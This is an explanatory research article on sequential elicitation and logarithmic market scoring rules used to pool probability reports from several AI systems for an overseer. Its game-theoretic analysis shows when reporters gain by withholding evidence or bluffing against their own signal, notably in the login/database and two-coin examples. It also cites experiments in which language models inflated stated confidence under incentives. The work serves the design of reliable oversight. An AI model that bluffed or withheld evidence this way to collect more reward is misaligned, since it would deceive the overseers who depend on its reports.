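# Strategic withholding and bluffing by AI reporters in sequential elicitation

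## What is sequential elicitation, and how are the reporters paid?

Sequential elicitation is a way to get one probability estimate from several informed parties by asking them one after another and letting each see the earlier answers. Once the truth is known, each party receives a payment that depends on how much its answer improved the running estimate. The method grew out of prediction markets, where people bet on whether an event will happen and the market price serves as a shared forecast. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) introduced the market scoring rule, the form of the method that most later theory uses.

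This arrangement is easy to apply to AI oversight. Suppose an overseer, either a person or another program, wants to know how likely a piece of software is to have a security flaw. Several AI systems, the reporters, have examined the software with different tools, so each has evidence the others lack. The overseer questions them in turn, and each sees the estimate left by the previous one. The danger is that a reporter withholds its evidence, or reports the opposite of it, because doing so earns it more over the whole exchange.

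Most of the theory concerns human traders, so applying it to AI reporters is an inference. The inference is fairly safe mathematically, because the theorems require a party that maximizes its expected pay and updates its beliefs correctly, and that party need not be human. Whether real AI systems behave this way is an empirical question.

### What pay means for an AI system

A language model has no use for money, but reward during training could take its place. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. The scoring formula can be the same one a market uses. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score of the model's stated confidence in its own answer as the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies scores from the same family to models that reason before they answer.

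Those schemes score one model at a time. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, score messages in a conversation. Their agents must pick the best of several options from a table of ratings, but each agent sees only part of the table. After every message, a separate program calculates the probability of the correct option given the information each listener now has. The message earns the total drop in the listeners' "surprisal", which is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. A rating that raises the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners earns two bits, and repeating it earns nothing. Because the program can compare each statement with the table, the scheme has safeguards that a market lacks. It penalises fabricated ratings, and it does not punish an honest rating that temporarily misleads the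 listeners.

The overseer can also set a reporter's reward by stating a goal in the prompt. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), three language models traded in turn in a prediction market. In some prompts the goal was to maximise the model's payoff for the current round, and in others it was to maximise the sum over all the rounds in which the model trades. A stated goal influences reports less than a trained one, but it does change them. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) held each model's answer and evidence fixed, then asked for its confidence again under different stated payoffs. When the only payoff was for being among the most confident agents, stated confidence was 0.218 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than under a neutral request.

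The two prompts in Galanis's experiment mark the distinction between myopic and non-myopic reporters, which is central to this subject. A myopic reporter maximises its pay for the current report and ignores later ones. How the designer assigns rewards in training probably determines which kind of reporter results, though this is an inference. Rewarding each report separately pushes a model towards myopia. Adding up the rewards over a whole conversation and crediting the total to every turn can teach it to give up some reward on an early report to gain more later.

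### Scoring a single forecast

Each reporter holds a signal, which is its private information about the question. Suppose two reporters, Alice and Bob, are examining a program, and half of all programs of this kind contain the flaw. Alice has run a scanner that raises an alarm on 80% of flawed programs and 20% of sound ones. Bob has run a stress test that crashes 90% of flawed programs and 40% of sound ones. The two tools err independently. If the scanner raises an alarm, Alice should assign the flaw a probability of 0.8. If Bob learns of the alarm and his own test crashes the program, he should assign it a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4), which is 0.9.

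Alice and Bob can reason about each other because they have a common prior. Before any tool runs, both assign the same probabilities to every combination of truth and signals, and each knows that the other does. Bob does not see whether the alarm sounded, but he knows how often it sounds and how often it is wrong, so he can infer Alice's signal from her report.

The overseer now needs a payment formula that makes honesty the best policy. An obvious formula fails. Say the overseer pays a reporter r when it has stated probability r and the flaw turns out to exist, and 1 − r when the flaw does not exist. A reporter with belief 0.7 expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r, which keeps growing until r reaches 1. The formula rewards exaggeration. A proper scoring rule is a formula without this defect: a single report earns most, in expectation, when it states the reporter's true belief. (When no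 other report does equally well, the rule is strictly proper, and the rules below all are.)

In 1950, Brier proposed a well-known quadratic rule in meteorology that penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. The statistician I. J. Good added the logarithmic rule two years later. Under this rule, a reporter who states probability r earns log₂ r if the event happens and log₂(1 − r) if it does not. The general form multiplies these amounts by a scale factor, b, that sets how much a bit is worth. Here b is 1.

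Showing that the logarithmic rule is proper takes only a couple of lines. Suppose the reporter believes p and states r. Compared with stating p, it gives up on average

D(p‖r) = p log₂(p/r) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

D is the relative entropy of p and r, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It cannot be negative because the logarithm is concave, which means that a weighted average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the weighted average. With weights p and 1 − p, the ratios r/p and (1 − r)/(1 − p) average to r + (1 − r) = 1, whose logarithm is zero. The average of their base-2 logarithms, which is −D, is therefore at most zero. D equals zero only when r = p, so any other report lowers the reporter's expected score.

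Under the logarithmic rule, a reporter's pay depends only on the probability it gave to the answer that turned out to be true, not on how it spread the rest. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, notes that no other proper rule has this property when a question has more than two possible answers. However, a reporter that gives probability zero to something that then happens earns minus infinity. Designers of training rewards therefore set a minimum probability, which Chen and colleagues put at 0.0001 in the calculation.

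### Scoring a sequence of forecasts

Scoring several reporters separately gives the overseer several probabilities but no good way to combine them. The right combined estimate depends on what evidence each reporter saw, which the overseer can't tell from the probabilities alone. If two reporters both say 0.8, the combined estimate should still be 0.8 if they saw the same alarm, but 0.94 if each saw an independent alarm of the same quality.

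Hanson's answer was to let everyone share a single scoring rule. There is one current estimate, which the overseer sets at the start. A reporter in its turn may change it to anything, and it then receives the score of the new estimate minus the score of the old one:

pay = s(new estimate) − s(old estimate),

where s is the score that a proper rule assigns once the outcome is known. One can picture each reporter taking over the rule by paying off its predecessor. For a lone reporter the scheme is just an ordinary scoring rule with a fixed fee. When there are many it works as a market with an automatic dealer, and moving the estimate to 0.8 amounts to buying shares that pay 1 if the flaw exists until their price has climbed to 0.8.

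In the software example the overseer starts at 0.5. Alice moves the estimate to 0.8, Bob moves it to 0.9, and later an audit settles whether the flaw is there. The payments, in bits, are these:

| | Flaw exists | No flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, 0.5 to 0.8 | log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.678 | log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.322 |
| Bob, 0.8 to 0.9 | log₂(0.9/0.8) = 0.170 | log₂(0.1/0.2) = −1.000 |
| Both together | 0.848 | −2.322 |

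The possible losses are large, but the reporters consider them unlikely. Alice gives the flaw a probability of 0.8 and so expects to gain 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322, or 0.278 bits. Bob expects to gain 0.053 bits. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) state in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that a reporter that moves the estimate from q to its own belief p expects to earn exactly D(p‖q), the relative entropy between the new estimate and the old. An honest reporter therefore never expects to lose, and it expects to gain whenever it disagrees with the current estimate, whether it raises or lowers it. If Bob's stress test had ended without a crash, Bob would have lowered the estimate from 0.8 to 0.4 and expected to gain 0.551 bits, about ten times the expected gain from reporting the crash, because the clean run would have reversed the earlier conclusion, whereas the crash only strengthened it.

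The bottom row of the table shows why the overseer can afford many reporters. Alice's payment adds the score of the 0.8 estimate and Bob's subtracts it, so the two cancel. In a longer sequence, every intermediate score cancels in the same way (the sum telescopes), so the overseer pays a total of the final estimate's score minus the first estimate's score, however many reporters there are.

This also limits the overseer's total payout. The best possible final estimate gives the true answer probability 1, which scores zero, so the overseer can pay at most minus the logarithm of the probability it first gave the true answer. That is one bit if it started at 0.5, and log₂ n if it started with equal probabilities on n possible answers. An uneven start raises the worst case, so an overseer that starts with probability 0.9 on the wrong one of two answers can lose 3.32 bits. But if the starting probabilities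 honestly reflect its beliefs, Hanson shows that its expected loss is at most the entropy of those beliefs, here 0.47 bits. *Evidence Markets* (2026), which still treats the logarithmic version as canonical, describes the loss as the cost of aggregating information. If a hundred reporters were instead each scored separately from 0.5, the overseer could have to pay a hundred bits.

### The last report is truthful, and earlier ones need not be

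Suppose a reporter finds the estimate at q and will never report again. Its pay for moving the estimate to r is s(r) − s(q). It cannot affect s(q), so it maximizes its expected pay by maximizing the expected value of s(r). Because the rule is proper, it does this by setting r to its true belief, which includes whatever it has inferred from earlier reports. This proof applies to any reporter's last report, including the only report of a reporter with one turn. It also applies to every report by a myopic reporter, which treats each turn as its last.

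Now let Alice report, then Bob, then Alice again, after which the truth comes out. This three-report game is the smallest one in which strategy can matter, and the literature uses it as its basic test case. Write r₀ for the opening estimate and r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the three reports. Over her two turns Alice earns

s(r₁) − s(r₀) + s(r₃) − s(r₂).

The proof relied on the reporter being unable to affect the subtracted score. Here Alice can affect s(r₂), because Bob reads r₁ before choosing r₂. If her first report leads him to a worse r₂, she can gain more by correcting it later. Hanson concedes in a note to his 2003 paper that the argument for honesty ignores how a report affects later reports, and therefore the reporter's later profits.

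Alice can use that influence in two ways. She can withhold some or all of her signal from the report, either for good or until a later turn (delay). In *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, Chen, Reeves and colleagues call all of this strategic reticence, including moving the estimate only partway. Alice can also bluff by reporting against her signal to mislead Bob, so that she can then be paid for correcting him.

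The software example shows both. Alice has seen the alarm. She can truthfully report 0.8, leave the estimate at 0.5 and wait, or report 0.2, which would be the truthful report if the scanner had stayed silent. Assume that Bob treats a report of 0.2 or 0.8 as truthful and learns nothing from a 0.5. He then reports his updated belief, and Alice finishes by moving the estimate to what the two signals jointly imply, which is 0.9 if Bob's test crashed the program and 0.4 if it did not. Alice's expected payments, calculated after she sees the alarm, are as follows.

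| Alice's first report | Alice, first turn | Alice, last turn | Alice, total | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (truth) | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.153 |
| 0.5 (delay) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.231 |
| 0.2 (bluff) | −0.922 | 0.922 | 0 | 0.431 |

The proof left out the last-turn income in the bottom two rows, which is not small. If Alice bluffs, she collects 0.922 bits for correcting an error she introduced herself. In this example she loses the same amount by introducing it, so the bluff earns her nothing overall, and delay also earns less than truthful reporting. The amounts differ with other signals. Whether the later income can exceed what a reporter gives up early depends on whether the reporters' signals overlap, so that each is worth less once the other is known (informational substitutes), or complete each other, so that each is worth more (informational complements).

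Each row of the table adds up to the same 0.431 bits, again because the payments telescope. The game starts at 0.5 and ends at the pooled estimate whatever Alice says first, so her opening affects only how the total is divided between her and Bob. Her best opening is therefore the one that leaves Bob the least, and Chen and colleagues build their analysis of the game on this.

### What counts as an equilibrium

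In the table, Bob takes Alice's reports at face value, but a good analysis cannot assume he will. If Alice always reported 0.2 after an alarm and 0.8 after silence, Bob would infer an alarm from 0.2 and silence from 0.8, and the lie would mislead nobody. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each reporter and a set of beliefs about what each report means. In an equilibrium, no reporter can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. For example, when Bob sees 0.8, he must assign an alarm the probability implied by Alice's actual strategy.

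In the three-report game, Bob reports only once, so he is truthful, and Alice is truthful in her last report. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium if Alice cannot gain from an untruthful first report when Bob expects a truthful one.

An honest Alice never leaves the estimate at 0.5, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what Bob should believe if she does. The stricter definition, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, restricts beliefs after such unexpected reports, while the weak version does not. *Gaming Prediction Markets* uses the strict version to show that a particular equilibrium exists and the weak version to show that no equilibrium of some kind exists, which gives the stronger result in each case. The paper also points out that in any equilibrium with bluffing, Alice must randomize between bluffing and telling the truth, because Bob could otherwise invert her lie to recover the truth.

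Equilibria of this kind can be hard to find. In *Designing Informative Securities*, which models traders who take turns indefinitely, Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan (2012) called it an open question whether prediction markets always have such an equilibrium. They therefore studied myopic traders alongside strategic ones. Myopic traders report their current beliefs at every turn, so their behavior can be predicted without finding an equilibrium.

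### The assumptions behind the results

The guarantee for a last report and the basic analysis of the three-report game depend on several assumptions, and real AI reporters may violate any of them.

Reporters are risk neutral, meaning they care about their average pay, not its spread. Alice's honest report is a gamble because it will probably gain her 0.678 bits but could lose her 1.322. A cautious reporter would therefore move the estimate less than it believes it should. With people, overseers can correct for this by paying in lottery tickets. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so risk neutrality may describe a trained model better than a human trader. That is an inference, however, and it is weak evidence about a model whose pay exists only in its prompt.

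The common prior lets reporters interpret each other's reports correctly. If Bob misjudges how often Alice's scanner gives false alarms, he will misread an honest report, and the estimate will be wrong even though nobody lied. The order of the reports must also be common knowledge, because a reporter can plan for its own later turn, or guard against someone else's, only if it knows that turn is coming.

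Somebody must also observe the outcome. Hanson limited his scheme to questions that people can settle afterwards with little controversy. An audit of the software would meet this condition, but many questions that matter in AI oversight have no such audit, and the overseer may have to base the pay on its own final belief.

Finally, the reporter must have no stake beyond its score. Zhou and colleagues show that this condition is easily broken. Under a quadratic score with weight η, overstating one's belief by d lowers the expected score by ηd², so an exaggeration of 0.05 lowers it by only 0.0025η. If the overseer also gives reporters above a cutoff something of fixed value, such as influence over the decision, a reporter just below the cutoff gains by exaggerating, and no finite η removes this incentive for every reporter. Among the language models they tested, adding a proper score to the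 selection benefit cut average inflation from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still exaggerated enough to cross the cutoff, compared with 95.8% without the score.

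## When does a reporter do best by telling everything at once?

If all of these assumptions hold, the reporters' evidence alone determines whether Alice should be honest in her first report. Chen and colleagues identified a broad class of evidence for which she should. In this class, the truth is already settled, each reporter has taken its own noisy reading of it, and the errors in those readings have unrelated causes.

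### Two sensors

The simplest case has two equally good sensors. Suppose Bob swaps his stress test for a scanner that, like Alice's, is right 80% of the time, and the two scanners err independently.

The first speaker expects to earn 0.278 bits, as Alice did before. The second speaker has equally good evidence, but the first report has already revealed part of what it shows. The two readings agree with probability 0.68, which moves the estimate only from 0.8 to 0.94 (or from 0.2 to 0.06) and earns the second speaker 0.117 bits on average. If they conflict, which happens with probability 0.32, the estimate returns to 0.5 and the second speaker earns 0.322 bits. The second speaker therefore expects 0.182 bits, about a third less than the first. A third scanner of the same kind, speaking last, would expect only 0.133.

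In the three-report game, Alice can choose her opening report as well as her place in the order. The table gives her expected pay for five opening reports after her scanner has raised an alarm. Bob takes any report from 0.2 to 0.8 at face value. He knows that one scanner cannot justify more than 0.8, so he reads anything higher as 0.8.

| Alice's first report | First turn | Last turn | Total | Cost of not telling the truth |
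|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (exaggeration) | 0.214 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.064 |
| 0.8 (truth) | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 | 0 |
| 0.65 (halfway) | 0.200 | 0.053 | 0.253 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 (delay) | 0 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.096 |
| 0.2 (bluff) | −0.922 | 0.809 | −0.113 | 0.391 |

Alice does best by telling the truth, but the margin depends on the alternative. Bluffing leaves her with a loss, while going only halfway to the truth lowers her score by a fortieth of a bit, so even a weak outside motive could outweigh that small penalty.

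### What kind of evidence qualifies

The scanners' readings are conditionally independent signals. If ω is the truth and a and b are the two readings, then

P(a, b | ω) = P(a | ω) × P(b | ω).

Once someone knows whether the flaw exists, Alice's reading no longer helps them predict Bob's. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a factory batch made from either good or poor materials. A product breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the materials are good and 0.1 if they are poor, and each buyer sees only whether their own product broke.

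Conditionally independent signals can still be related before the truth is known. If half of all batches are poor, a buyer whose product breaks should raise their estimate of the chance that another buyer's will break from 5.5% to 9.2%, because the batch now looks poor. In the same way, an alarm from Alice's scanner raises the chance of an alarm from Bob's from 0.5 to 0.68. This link puts a reporter who waits at a disadvantage, because Alice's and Bob's evidence partly predict each other.

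Two further conditions exclude ties. Signals must be informative, meaning that every possible reading changes the reporter's belief, and distinct, meaning that no two readings lead the same reporter to the same belief. Neither condition is very restrictive, since one can drop useless readings from the model and merge equivalent ones.

Conditional independence also means that Alice can give Bob everything he needs from her by stating a probability. Bob can combine her 0.8 with his own reading by Bayes' rule without knowing what tool she used or how often it errs. Chu and Shen (2026) tested this with language models in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* Three agents each received a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time, along with a shared inspection result, and stated a probability. A fixed formula that corrected for the shared evidence recovered the exact pooled answer in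 all 32 patterns of readings, for both sizes of the Qwen model they tested. In another task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and the other knew the product's specifications, so the two facts mattered only in combination. The same formula gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that saw the underlying facts got all 60.

### Why full disclosure leaves Bob the least

Alice's best opening is still the one that leaves Bob the least of their fixed total, which is 0.461 bits with the two scanners. Chen and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that this opening is the truth when the signals are conditionally independent. The proof uses entropy, written H, which measures average uncertainty in bits. Let X be Alice's first report, A her reading and B Bob's reading. Then H(B | X) is the uncertainty about Bob's reading that remains once Alice's report is known.

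1. Alice's reports should be accurate as probabilities. Suppose her strategy leads her to report 0.6 in situations where the flaw exists 70% of the time. Bob knows her strategy, so he can earn something just by moving 0.6 to 0.7, before he uses his own reading at all. Alice would leave him less by reporting 0.7 herself.

2. Against such a strategy, Bob's expected pay equals the amount by which his reading reduces uncertainty about the truth, H(ω | X) − H(ω | X, B).

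3. Information is symmetric: Bob's reading reveals exactly as much about the truth as the truth reveals about Bob's reading. His pay therefore also equals H(B | X) − H(B | X, ω).

4. Given the truth, Alice's report is no help in predicting Bob's reading, so the second term is simply H(B | ω). This is the noise in Bob's scanner, 0.722 bits, and nothing Alice does can change it.

5. That leaves H(B | X). Alice computes her report from her reading, perhaps with some randomness added, and so the report cannot reveal more about Bob's reading than her reading does. H(B | X) is never smaller than H(B | A), and the truthful report brings it down to that minimum.

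In the two-scanner example, if Alice stays silent, the market has a full bit of uncertainty about Bob's reading, and he earns 1 − 0.722 = 0.278. If she reports truthfully, the uncertainty falls to 0.904 bits and he earns 0.904 − 0.722 = 0.182. He earns less because her report has already made his reading less surprising to the market. The fourth step relies on conditional independence. Without it, Alice's report could also change the second term (0.722 here), and full disclosure might no longer be the opening that leaves Bob the least.

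### From Bob's profit to an equilibrium

Theorem 1 averages over everything Alice's scanner might show. That leaves open whether she might prefer to wait after some particular reading. Chen and colleagues settle this with a simpler game, in which each reporter speaks once and Alice, having seen her reading, chooses who goes first. Their Theorem 3 states that choosing herself is an equilibrium whatever she has seen. When the current estimate is one that a reading of hers could plausibly have produced, her advantage from going first is

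D(P(B | Alice's reading) ‖ P(B | current estimate)).

This is the relative entropy between Alice's forecast of Bob's reading and the forecast of somebody who believes the current estimate. It is zero only if Alice already agrees with the estimate, and otherwise she does better by going first. After an alarm, she expects Bob's reading to be an alarm with probability 0.68, whereas the opening estimate implies 0.5. The formula then gives 0.096 bits, the loss from delay shown in the table. In the original stress test example, Alice expected a crash with probability 0.8, against 0.65 for an uninformed observer. The formula gives 0.078 bits, which matches her loss from delaying.

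The three-report game reduces to whether Alice should speak before or after Bob. Suppose Alice considers opening with a false report r. Since payments telescope, moving straight to the truth pays the same as moving to r and then immediately to the truth. We can therefore treat both plans as starting with the same move to r. Alice then speaks before Bob in the honest plan and after him in the dishonest one. By Theorem 3, she prefers the honest plan, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the three-report game (Theorem 5).

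Chen and colleagues had already shown in 2007 that honest reporting is an equilibrium of this game. The 2009 paper adds that, when signals are informative and distinct, it is the only one (Theorem 6). This matters to an overseer because, if dishonest equilibria also existed, the reporters might settle on one of them. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes held back or bluffed. Bob would know her strategy and, by Theorem 1, earn more than he would against an honest Alice, leaving her with less. She could then do better by switching to the truth. Bob, expecting her old strategy, might misread her at first, but his mistake would lower his own pay, and she would collect the difference on her last turn.

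### More reporters and more rounds

With many reporters, everyone who speaks between a reporter's last two turns can be treated as a single, better-informed Bob, because their combined evidence is still conditionally independent of that reporter's own. Working backwards from the last turn, Chen and colleagues conclude that everyone reports truthfully at the first opportunity in any game with finitely many reporters and turns (Theorem 9). They again prove uniqueness when signals are informative and distinct.

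Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, reach the same conclusion from a more general theory, but note an exception to uniqueness. Suppose the order is Alice, Bob, Alice, Bob, Carol. If Alice tells everything on her first turn, her second adds nothing, so Bob can report on either of his turns for the same reward. They therefore conclude that everyone reports truthfully before the next newcomer's first turn. The exception matters to an overseer who can stop the questioning early, because Bob loses nothing by waiting until his second turn.

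Truthful reporting remains an equilibrium in games with no fixed last round, since all the evidence is out once everyone has had one turn, and a reporter who bluffed and came back later would again be playing a losing three-report game. Theorem 11 proves that it is the only equilibrium in which all the information comes out by some definite turn (a "finite" equilibrium). The paper's abstract omits this restriction, but the proof depends on it. The proof takes the last bluff in a supposed dishonest equilibrium and shows that the bluffer would have done better by telling the truth, so it doesn't rule out equilibria in which the bluffing never stops. An overseer can avoid this gap by announcing a last round.

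### The scoring rule matters too

All of these results are for the logarithmic rule and do not carry over to every proper rule. Chen and Waggoner give a counterexample for the quadratic rule, again with two sensors that are each right 80% of the time, but with a prior of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The first speaker expects to gain 0.030 points and the second 0.038, so a reporter does better by waiting. Going first is better under the logarithmic rule, where the expected gains are 0.105 bits for the first speaker and 0.085 for the second.

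This happens because the second contrary reading changes the estimate more than the first. The first lowers it from 0.9 to 0.69, and the second lowers it to 0.36. The logarithmic rule offsets this by giving relatively more credit for changes near certainty, where the first speaker starts. Flaws that overseers look for are often rare, so lopsided priors like this one should be common. An overseer that trains its reporters with a quadratic score therefore cannot assume that conditional independence will make them report honestly.

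### Which oversight tasks look like this

The closest match is a task in which several models separately examine the same finished piece of work. The work does not change during the review, the answer exists before anyone reports, and each model's finding is a fallible reading of that answer. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent scientific papers and had twelve AI systems review them. On the astrophysics papers, the best system found 70.6% of the errors. The study did not use a market scoring rule to reward the reviewers, so it shows that the setting is realistic but not whether reviewers in it would be honest.

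Even here the match is imperfect, because reviewers' findings are still related once we know that an error exists. Zubeldia and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant errors, and almost every system found more of the blatant ones. If one reviewer finds an error, it is therefore more likely to be blatant, and other reviewers are more likely to find it too.

Models also share mistakes that question difficulty does not explain. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's accuracy was 22 percentage points lower than independent judges would have achieved, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of that shortfall. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average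 error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found a correlation of 0.70 among copies of one model trading under a logarithmic market scoring rule, and about 0.40 between different models. The problem may get worse as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

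These numbers mean that many panels of language models violate the theorem's condition, but their members don't necessarily gain by waiting. If the two scanners' errors had a correlation of 0.56, the first speaker would still expect 0.278 bits, but the second would expect only 0.055, because it would mostly be repeating the first. If the scanners always erred together, the second would gain nothing. Shared errors of this simple kind therefore strengthen the case for speaking early. But they harm the estimate if Bob wrongly believes that the errors are independent, because he will then estimate 0.94 after two alarms instead of the correct 0.85.

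The opposite kind of dependence rewards waiting. For example, two scanners might each be right 80% of the time but never wrong together. When they agree, they are certainly right, so the second reading adds more information than the first (0.322 bits against 0.278). An overseer could create something like this by pairing models that cover each other's blind spots. It is safer to choose models whose errors are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues came close by pairing leading models with smaller open-weight ones, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.07.

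Dividing the work among specialists moves a task further from the theorem's conditions. One of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested assigns citations, mathematics and numerical results to separate specialist modules. If the overseer asks whether the whole paper is free of errors, each specialist holds a different part of the answer rather than a separate reading of the same answer. When signals are independent in this way, the result for honest reporting reverses. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets*, studied the three-report game while allowing the evidence to have any structure. They found cases in which Alice does best by revealing part of her signal, rather than all or none of it, even when that signal is a single yes or no.

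## When does a reporter gain by waiting or lying?

Suppose two specialists have inspected a program, Alice its login code and Bob its database code. Each part is weak with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The overseer asks whether attackers will break into the program within a year. The probability of a break-in is 0.9 if both parts are weak, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.1 if both are sound.

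Alice's and Bob's findings are independent signals, meaning that

P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b).

Chen and colleagues give the example of an election, in which each voter knows one vote and the votes together decide the result. Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, compare signals to jigsaw pieces when the question is about the finished picture. In both examples the signals help cause the answer, whereas in the scanner example the flaw caused the alarm.

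Informative signals cannot be both independent and conditionally independent given the outcome. Once someone knows whether a break-in happened, Alice's finding helps them guess Bob's. If attackers got in although the login code was sound, the probability that the database code was weak is 0.83. If they got in and the login code was weak, that probability drops to 0.64, because the login code alone might explain the break-in.

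### The second speaker earns more

The overseer's initial estimate is 0.5. If Alice speaks first, she moves it to 0.7 when the login code is weak and to 0.3 when it is sound, and she expects to earn 0.119 bits either way. Bob, speaking second, expects to earn 0.147 bits. Their findings are equally informative, and each moves the estimate by 0.2 whoever goes first, but the first speaker earns less because under the logarithmic rule a move of a given size earns least around 0.5, where the first speaker starts.

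Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues generalises this. If signals are independent and the opening estimate equals the prior, the opening report that leaves Bob the least is no report at all. They prove it by taking any strategy in which Alice makes two or more different reports and showing that she can leave Bob less by partly merging them. The entropy formula from the proof of Theorem 1 gives a shorter route. Bob's expected pay is

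H(B | X) − H(B | X, ω),

where X is again Alice's report and B is Bob's signal. With the scanners, Alice could change only the first term. Now she can change only the second. Her report cannot help anyone predict Bob's finding, so the first term stays at one bit. The second term is the uncertainty about Bob's finding that would remain if someone knew both her report and the truth. It is 0.881 bits if she stays silent and 0.853 if she is honest, so her honesty raises Bob's pay from 0.119 to 0.147.

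Theorem 4 extends this to each of Alice's findings separately, using the order-choosing game of Theorem 3. In equilibrium she sends Bob first whatever she has found. Her expected advantage from going second is

Σ P(b) D(P(ω | a, b) ‖ P(ω | b)) − D(P(ω | a) ‖ P(ω)),

where the sum runs over Bob's possible signals. This cannot be negative because relative entropy is convex: if we average several pairs of distributions using the same weights, the two averages are no further apart than the pairs were on average. In the software example the advantage is 0.028 bits.

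### Lying to someone who believes it

In the three-report game, Alice can also try to mislead Bob. The table shows her expected pay when she has found that the login code is weak. Bob assumes a report of 0.3 or 0.7 is honest and learns nothing from a report of 0.5.

| Alice's first report | First turn | Last turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (truth) | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 (silence) | 0 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
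| 0.3 (bluff) | −0.370 | 0.634 | 0.264 |

Bluffing earns more than twice as much as telling the truth. It also takes nearly all of the 0.266 bits that the overseer expects to award, leaving Bob with 0.002.

Lemma 6 of the same paper gives the gain from a bluff for any kind of signal. Suppose Alice has seen a but reports as if she had seen ã. Since payments telescope, we can treat the bluff as an honest report followed immediately by a move to the false one. The extra move costs her D(P(ω | a) ‖ P(ω | ã)). Bob then combines the false signal with his own signal b, and Alice earns D(P(ω | a, b) ‖ P(ω | ã, b)) by correcting him. Compared with honesty, she gains

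Δ = Σ P(b | a) D(P(ω | a, b) ‖ P(ω | ã, b)) − D(P(ω | a) ‖ P(ω | ã)).

For the two scanners, Δ is 0.809 − 1.200, a loss of 0.391 bits. For the login and database code, it is 0.634 − 0.489, a gain of 0.145 bits.

The sign changes because of what Alice's signal implies about Bob's. If her scanner sounds an alarm, Bob gets an alarm with probability 0.68, compared with 0.32 if hers is silent. So if she gets an alarm but pretends her scanner was silent, Bob's reading will probably contradict her. With independent signals, this problem doesn't arise, because the probabilities of Bob's signals are the same whatever Alice has seen. Averaging P(ω | a, b) over Bob's signals gives P(ω | a), and averaging P(ω | ã, b) with the same weights gives P(ω | ã). The amount Alice loses by bluffing is then the relative entropy between the two averages, and the amount she gains is the average of the relative entropies.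 By convexity, the gain is at least as large as the loss.

Chen and colleagues exclude ties by adding a general informativeness condition, which requires each reporter's own signal to affect the correct estimate whatever the other reporters have seen. The software example meets this condition because the correct estimate always depends on Alice's finding. It is either 0.5 or 0.9 if the database code is weak, and either 0.1 or 0.5 if the code is sound. Under this condition, every bluff against a trusting Bob yields a strict gain, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium of the three-report game (Theorem 7).

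That result shows only that Bob cannot go on trusting Alice. Finding out what she does once he stops trusting her takes more work.

### The two-coin game

In 2007, Chen and colleagues introduced a game simple enough to solve by hand. Alice and Bob each see one fair coin, and the question is whether both coins landed heads. The estimate starts at 1/4.

If Alice reports honestly, she moves the estimate to 1/2 when she has heads and to 0 when she has tails. The first move earns her 0.208 bits on average and the second 0.415, so before seeing her coin she expects 0.311. Bob has nothing to add if Alice had tails. If she had heads, his coin determines the answer and earns him 1 bit, so before either of them sees a coin he expects 0.5. Together they expect 0.811.

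Now suppose Alice has tails and Bob trusts her. She pretends to have heads by reporting 1/2, and loses 0.585 bits by doing so. If Bob has heads, he concludes that both coins are heads and moves the estimate to 1. Alice knows that the answer is no, so she moves the estimate to 0 and collects an infinite payment. Even with a minimum probability of 0.0001, the bluff would earn her about 6 bits on average, more than seven times what the overseer expects to pay when both reporters are honest.

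The two-coin game does not meet the general informativeness condition, because once one coin is tails the other doesn't matter. Theorem 7 therefore does not cover it, but the size of that payment shows that honesty fails here too.

Theorem 8 looks for an equilibrium in a restricted version of the game. In her first report, Alice may only tell the truth or act as if she had heads. The choice matters only when she has tails. Say that she then bluffs with probability q, and that Bob knows q. If he has heads and sees a report of 1/2, he gives Alice's coin a probability of 1/(1 + q) of being heads and moves the estimate there. Alice's expected pay from a bluff is

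−0.585 + ½ log₂((1 + q)/q),

where the second term is her income from correcting him, halved because Bob has heads only half the time. The truth earns her 0.415.

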